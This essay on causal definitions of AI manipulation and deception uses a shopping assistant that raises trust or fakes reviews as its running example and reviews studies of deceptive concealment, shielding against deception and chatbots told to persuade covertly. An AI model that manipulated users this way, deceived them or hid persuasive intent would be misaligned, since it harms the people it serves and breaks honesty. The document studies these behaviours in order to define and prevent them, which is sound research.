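In online discussions of AI safety, one proposal attempts to define manipulation objectively using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings so that the two affect each other only through the blanket. A bacterium's blanket is roughly its membrane, while a person's would include her senses and how she interprets the information from them.

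Write H for the person's inner state, B for the boundary and E for everything outside. The boundary is intact if

P(Hₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, Bₜ, Eₜ) = P(Hₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, Bₜ),

which means that, once we know her present state and the state of the boundary, the outside world tells us nothing more about her next state. Influence that goes around the boundary makes the two sides unequal. On this proposal, such influence is an irresistible kind of manipulation, like something that pierces a bacterium's membrane. A substance that the bacterium lets in through its own channels is acceptable.

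It is hard to say what belongs to the boundary. An honest review and a flattering message both reach the shopper through her eyes, and both change her brain. If the boundary consists of her senses, neither bypasses it. If it consists of her conscious scrutiny, flattery may bypass it, but then the proposal is a version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason, and it has the same trouble with manipulators who offer good reasons. The proposal also differs from a test for mechanism changes. A subliminal message could bypass her scrutiny once without changing her rule, and a lesson that she considered carefully could change her rule permanently.

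### Intention and deception

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a precise definition of intent. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it if that action also guaranteed the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would not start the fire if he were sure of getting it anyway. But he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire for the money even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

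In the general version, the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂. It intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if Y is a smallest set for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y as it would be under π].

Ward and colleagues also limit Y to the circumstances in which its outcome matters to the choice. They prove that intention has the same graphical conditions as an instrumental control incentive. The assistant can therefore intend to change how the shopper buys through it but not how she buys in other shops, where it earns nothing, although the same change in her causes both effects.

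Ward and colleagues illustrate manipulation with a recommender whose user prefers either comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5. The user watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. The recommender gets 1 point whenever the user watches, so it does equally well by matching the preference or by always showing addictive content. The user's mechanism is the same under both policies, so a mechanism penalty would be zero for each. If the alternative is to show everyone comedies, the recommender intentionally causes drama lovers to watch under both policies, so intention doesn't separate them either. To call only one of them manipulative, the designer has to add that addictive content works against the user's preferences.

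The definition also has a purely behavioural version, which can help when a system's goals are unknown. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. Ward and colleagues tried this on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. The change suggests that its first reply was intended to get the user medical help. But the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to the danger, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

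Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against a related mistake. Suppose a program tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, but not in order to mislead. Shkolnikov proposes comparing false denials, which protect the gains from a trade, with false confessions to trades that never happened, which protect nothing. If a model favours only the falsehood that benefits it, this is evidence that the benefit of misleading people affects its choice. "Mechanism" here refers to the process inside the model, so even a good test for a deceptive mechanism would not show whether the person's decision rule had changed.

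A definition of deception has to cover both the deceiver and the deceived. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use one with three conditions: the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision, the second believes a false proposition, and the first does not believe it. They define belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false.

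In their first example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and chooses to defend or retreat. An enemy sees the choice and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for acting according to its type, which means defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. The enemy attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army therefore gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the enemy wrongly takes it to be strong. The deception works because the enemy keeps the same decision rule throughout, and that rule leads it to the right choice nine times in ten.

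Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing this. The first, a path-specific objective, removes the first agent's incentive to influence the second agent's decision. It made the army honest, but in a second game the first agent could earn points only by influencing the second agent's decision, so without that incentive it learned nothing. The other method, shielding, rejects any new policy that meets the definition of deception in any possible situation. It found the best honest policy in both games, so a definition that distinguishes deception from other influence can still allow teaching. However, the games are tiny, and the check has to go through every situation. It also assumes that the second agent's policy is fixed, so it would not cover an assistant that first changed how a shopper reads reviews and then took advantage of the change.

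## Where to draw the line between variable and mechanism

A designer who lists trust as a variable gets a mechanism penalty of 0 for the trust campaign, and one who leaves it out gets 0.8. If the choice between the two models is arbitrary, so is the penalty. To defend her choice, a designer could ask whether anyone can measure and set trust by itself, how long it lasts, and whether an ordinary action can change it without changing anything else. (The shopper's figures are again illustrative, and so are all the calculations from them below.)

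### Measuring and setting trust

Kenton and colleagues want it to be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable. The shopper's trust may not meet this standard, because there are problems both with measuring it by questionnaire and with using the campaign to change it.

*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) discusses the difference between a quantity and the reading on an instrument that measures it. As long as the two agree, passive observation cannot show which of them affects other things, and people often use one name for both. The difference matters once somebody can change one without the other. An assistant that loses reward whenever the shopper's questionnaire score rises could teach her to describe herself as a sceptic while she keeps buying whatever the brand sells. Her score would stay the same even though her trust had risen.

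"Set trust to 1" is also ambiguous, because different ways of setting trust may have different effects. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of a household's electricity use. Persuading someone not to start the dishwasher lowers use for now, but later use depends on whether they wash up by hand or run the machine in the evening. Similarly, a prompt refund and a campaign against people who write bad reviews might raise the shopper's trust score by the same amount, but she may still heed bad reviews after the refund and not after the campaign.

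The decision rule is easier to measure, by counting purchases after good and bad reviews, but nobody can set it to a chosen pair of numbers the way a shop can choose which review to display.

### How long the change lasts

In a repeated game, a mechanism stays fixed during a round and changes only between rounds. If a round is one visit to the shop, the shopper's trust belongs to the mechanism because it doesn't change during the visit. A good mood that wears off before she gets home is a variable. If a round is a month and the campaign changes her trust in the second week, trust is a variable too.

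The result also depends on how often she shops, even if her psychology is the same. Suppose again that each night she has a one in ten chance of going back to her old rule. If she visits daily, she still trusts the brand on the next visit with probability 0.9, so the campaign has changed how she responds over a series of reviews. If she visits once a month, the probability is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, and the campaign has affected little more than one purchase.

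Designers often choose the length of an episode for other reasons, such as the cost of training. An assistant trained on single conversations would then have a model in which any change that outlasts the conversation is a mechanism change, whatever its cause.

### Actions that change one thing

According to the principle of independent mechanisms, changing one mechanism in a correct causal graph leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one mechanism provides no information about the others. Janzing and Garrido Mejia illustrate this with a child who puts a ball on a sloping track, where two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers changes that dependence but not where children start the ball. To change the distribution of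 speeds without changing how likely each starting position is given the speed, somebody would have to change both the starting positions and the light barriers, and carefully match the two changes.

This asymmetry fits the idea that position causes speed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use it to define causal direction in cases where nobody can trace a physical signal from cause to effect. They start with a list of elementary actions, the simple things that people can do to a system. A causal graph is valid for that list if each action changes at most one of the factors

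P(xⱼ | paⱼ),

that is, the mechanism of one variable.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example from marketing. A campaign for laptops changes how many people decide to buy a laptop, but probably not how the decision to buy a laptop rucksack depends on the decision to buy a laptop. A campaign for rucksacks changes that dependence but does not change how many people buy laptops. The decision about the laptop is therefore the cause, even for a customer who buys the rucksack first to carry the laptop home in. They add that this is at best a good approximation, since an advertisement for rucksacks may remind some people that they wanted a laptop.

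By this standard, both models of the trust campaign are valid. The campaign changes only the distribution of trust in the variable model, and only the dependence of purchases on reviews in the mechanism model. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove a general result that explains why the models agree. If an action changes one mechanism in a graph, it still changes at most one after the modeller leaves out some variables, provided that no omitted variable is a common cause of two that remain. An action on an omitted variable becomes an action on its child.

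The proviso matters if trust affects not only whether the shopper buys but also whether she hands over her card details and recommends the brand, because trust is then a common cause of three decisions. If the graph omits trust, it shows one campaign changing three mechanisms at once, so either the campaign is not elementary or the graph is wrong. This is a good reason to list trust as a variable, since the campaign then changes only one mechanism. The reason doesn't apply if the campaign only convinces her that this brand's bad reviews come from cranks, and only her purchases change.

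The designer still has to decide which actions are elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia say that their framework cannot explain why some actions are more elementary than others. They also show that the answer can depend on circumstances. In a hutch with plenty of food, adding rabbits raises the total amount eaten but not the amount per rabbit. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total. By their definition, the causal arrow between the two quantities runs in opposite directions in the two cases.

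### Why independence fails for a decision rule

A person who learns how the world works will change her decision rule when the world changes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle of independent mechanisms doesn't hold for an agent's decision rule, or for any mechanism that matters to the agent's choice of rule.

Suppose, as before, that nine in ten well-reviewed products and three in ten badly reviewed ones are good. If 80% of products are well reviewed, 78% are good overall. A good product is worth 1 to the shopper and a bad one −1. The shop's review system then breaks down and assigns reviews at random. If she finds out, buying is worth 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 on average after either kind of review. She takes the better option nine times in ten, so her rule becomes (0.9, 0.9), the same as after the campaign.

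The breakdown directly affected only how reviews depend on quality, but it also changed her rule, contrary to the principle's first claim. The second claim fails too, because a researcher who sees her ignoring reviews has some evidence that the reviews are worthless. But until she finds out about the breakdown, her rule stays at (0.9, 0.1) and the first claim holds. A decision rule is therefore most independent over short periods, when the person has no time to learn.

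One way to deal with this is to keep the rule as a mechanism and draw an arrow into it from the mechanism of the reviews, as Kenton and colleagues do. The designer can instead add a variable for what the shopper believes about the reviews. The breakdown then changes her belief but not how she turns beliefs into purchases. This restores independence by moving part of the rule into a variable.

The criteria can therefore conflict. If the shopper's trust lasts for months and affects several of her decisions, its duration favors treating it as part of a mechanism, while the test of elementary actions favors treating it as a variable. Neither choice is a mistake, because the criteria serve different purposes. Duration indicates how far the harm may spread after the assistant has finished. A graph in which each action changes one mechanism is easier to update, because the designer can re-estimate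 that mechanism and keep the rest. Since a penalty mainly concerns harm, duration seems more relevant, but a designer who uses one model both to predict sales and to penalize influence may have good reason to follow the test of elementary actions.

### A penalty on the response function

A penalty can avoid much of this choice if it uses only quantities on which both models agree. One such quantity is the response function, the probability of each choice when somebody sets the evidence by intervention. For the shopper it is

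ρ(e) = P(buy | do(review = e)),

where "do" means that the experimenter picks the review. If ρ is her response function without the assistant's act and ρ′ the one with it, the penalty is

max over e of |ρ′(e) − ρ(e)|.

In the variable model, summing out trust gives a response function of (0.9, 0.1) without the campaign and (0.9, 0.9) with it. In the mechanism model, these pairs are the old and new decision rules. The penalty is therefore 0.8 in both models, and the designer cannot reduce it to 0 by adding a node for trust, because summing out trust removes that node.

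The experimenter has to set the review, preferably at random, because recorded purchases can mislead if trust affects which reviews a shopper reads.

The penalty still depends on what the designer counts as evidence. If she leaves reviews out of the model, the response function is a single number, the overall probability of buying.

| Act | Response function | Penalty with reviews in the model | Penalty without reviews |
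|---|---|---|---|
| Trust campaign | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Faked reviews | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Lesson in reading reviews | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| True news of free returns | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0.16 |

If the model leaves out reviews, the campaign's penalty falls to 0.16, because the shopper's response to good reviews, which didn't change, dominates the average, and faked reviews get the same penalty as the campaign. If the model includes reviews, faking them gets a penalty of 0, because it changes what she reads and not how she responds. Either way, the designer penalizes the assistant for teaching her, and penalizes it as much for true news about returns as for the campaign. Using the response function makes the penalty depend less on the graph, but the penalty cannot distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation.

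The designer must also choose when to make the comparison. If the shopper has a one in ten chance each night of going back to the old rule, the probability of buying after a bad review falls to about 0.48 within a week, and the penalty falls to about 0.38. Like a penalty on the probabilities of outcomes, this penalty can deter the campaign in advance only if the designer can forecast the shopper's new behaviour.

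### What a coarser model must preserve

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a condition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed: if two changes to the detailed variables amount to the same change in a coarse variable, they must have the same effects on the other coarse variables.

The mechanism model meets this condition for interventions on the review, since leaving trust out does no harm there. Any model of the shopper that is faithful in this sense must therefore have the same response function. The models make different predictions about what would happen if somebody set trust directly, but the penalty doesn't use those predictions.

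But "bad review" is a coarse variable too. Suppose nine in ten bad reviews complain about a product's colour and one in ten warns of a fire hazard. The assistant persuades the shopper to disregard safety warnings and nothing else, so she buys with probability 0.1 after a complaint about colour and 0.9 after a fire warning. Her average response to a bad review is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The penalty is 0.08, less than the 0.1 penalty for a lesson in reading reviews. If the designer lists the two kinds of bad review separately, the penalty is 0.8.

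The condition can also fail so badly that the direction of causation is unclear. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example using averages, adapted here to two shoppers. The first buys more when she trusts the brand more, while the second comes to trust it by buying it. A shop measures only their average trust and average purchases. If it wins the first shopper's trust, both averages rise, which suggests that trust causes purchases. If it instead gives the second shopper a discount, both averages also rise, which suggests that purchases cause trust. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that any consistency condition, however weak, holds for many of the broad variables in everyday causal claims. "Trust" is probably one of them, which is another reason to base a penalty on responses to specific evidence.

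### Data that would show a changed response

Most studies of persuasion ask people for their opinion before and after a message. This detects a change in opinion, but not whether they will respond differently to later evidence. Suppose a shopper thinks a new product has a 50% chance of being good. She also thinks that a good product gets a good review 90% of the time, and a bad product gets one 10% of the time. A campaign raises her estimate that the product is good to 90%. It could have done so in two ways.

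| | Chance that the product is good, before any review | After a good review | After a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Higher opinion, reviews count as before | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Higher opinion, reviews ignored | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Surveys just before and just after the campaign give 0.5 and 0.9 in both cases, so only her answers after a review distinguish them. In the second row, a good review still multiplies the odds by nine and a bad one still divides them by nine. In the third, reviews have no effect. A response-function penalty based on these answers would register both changes, at 0.4 and 0.8, because a higher starting opinion also leaves her with a higher opinion after a bad review. To find out whether she gives reviews less weight, a researcher has to compare how far they move her from her starting opinion.

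An experiment to detect this needs two random assignments. The researcher first randomizes who sees the campaign and later, perhaps in another shop, who sees a good review and who sees a bad one. The purchases of the four resulting groups give the average response function with and without the campaign, but not any individual's. Each shopper needs to read only one review, so she has little chance to learn from the test.

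### Recent persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours, moved agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

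The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The limit also changed length and speed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, but the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

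In a causal graph, this looks more like a change in the evidence people receive than in how they respond to it. If so, a response-function penalty could be close to 0 for much of the AI's influence, as it is for faked reviews. The similarity to faked reviews is uncomfortable because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

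In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it. The follow-up measured how long the changes in opinion and generosity lasted. It cannot show whether the conversations changed how participants weigh evidence, because it did not give them new evidence that varied from one person to another. Someone whose rating had returned to its old value might still weigh arguments on the subject differently.

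Researchers could also use the same data to test whether talking to an AI first, rather than a human, changed how far a later partner moved the same person. Participants in the policy experiments had about four conversations each on average, and the platform randomly assigned them an AI or a human partner each time. The main statistical model adjusts only for the number of conversations the person had already had.

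A shopping experiment more closely resembles the trust campaign. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and varied how participants found them.

| How participants chose | Sponsored labels and warning | Chose a sponsored book |
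|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | No | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | No | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | No | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | Yes | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | No | 40.7% |

The researchers varied two pieces of evidence, the labels and the warning. Among people whom the chatbot tried to persuade, these made a difference of 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. To find out whether persuasion weakened the response to labels, we would also need to know how people respond to labels when a chatbot describes the books neutrally, but no group in the experiment had labels without persuasion. If labels also make little difference when the descriptions are neutral, the participants don't care about sponsorship.

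Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking $1, then chose again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that faced persuasion, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. This measures a response to new evidence, but everyone received the disclosure, so we don't know what they would have chosen the second time without it. The disclosure also meant different things to different groups, since the search group learned about the order of a list and the others learned that a chatbot had been trying to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues interpret the larger fall as a reaction against manipulation.

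*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) is the study that comes closest to measuring later responses. Over several weeks, participants judged whether items were genuine or fake, and they were 21 percentage points more accurate with an AI's help than without it. But by the fourth week, their accuracy when judging new items alone straight after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points. The fall was concentrated on fake items, which suggests that people had become less vigilant and not just more confused.

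Here the evidence is new and varies between genuine and fake, so the results concern how people respond, not just what they believe. But they don't clearly indicate a lasting change in the decision rule, because participants' accuracy had not changed significantly when they judged items alone before that week's session with the AI. The loss of vigilance may therefore wear off between sessions, in which case a designer who treats each week as an episode would call it a variable. To attribute the loss to the AI rather than to fatigue or harder items, researchers would need to compare these participants with people who judged the same items over the same weeks without AI.
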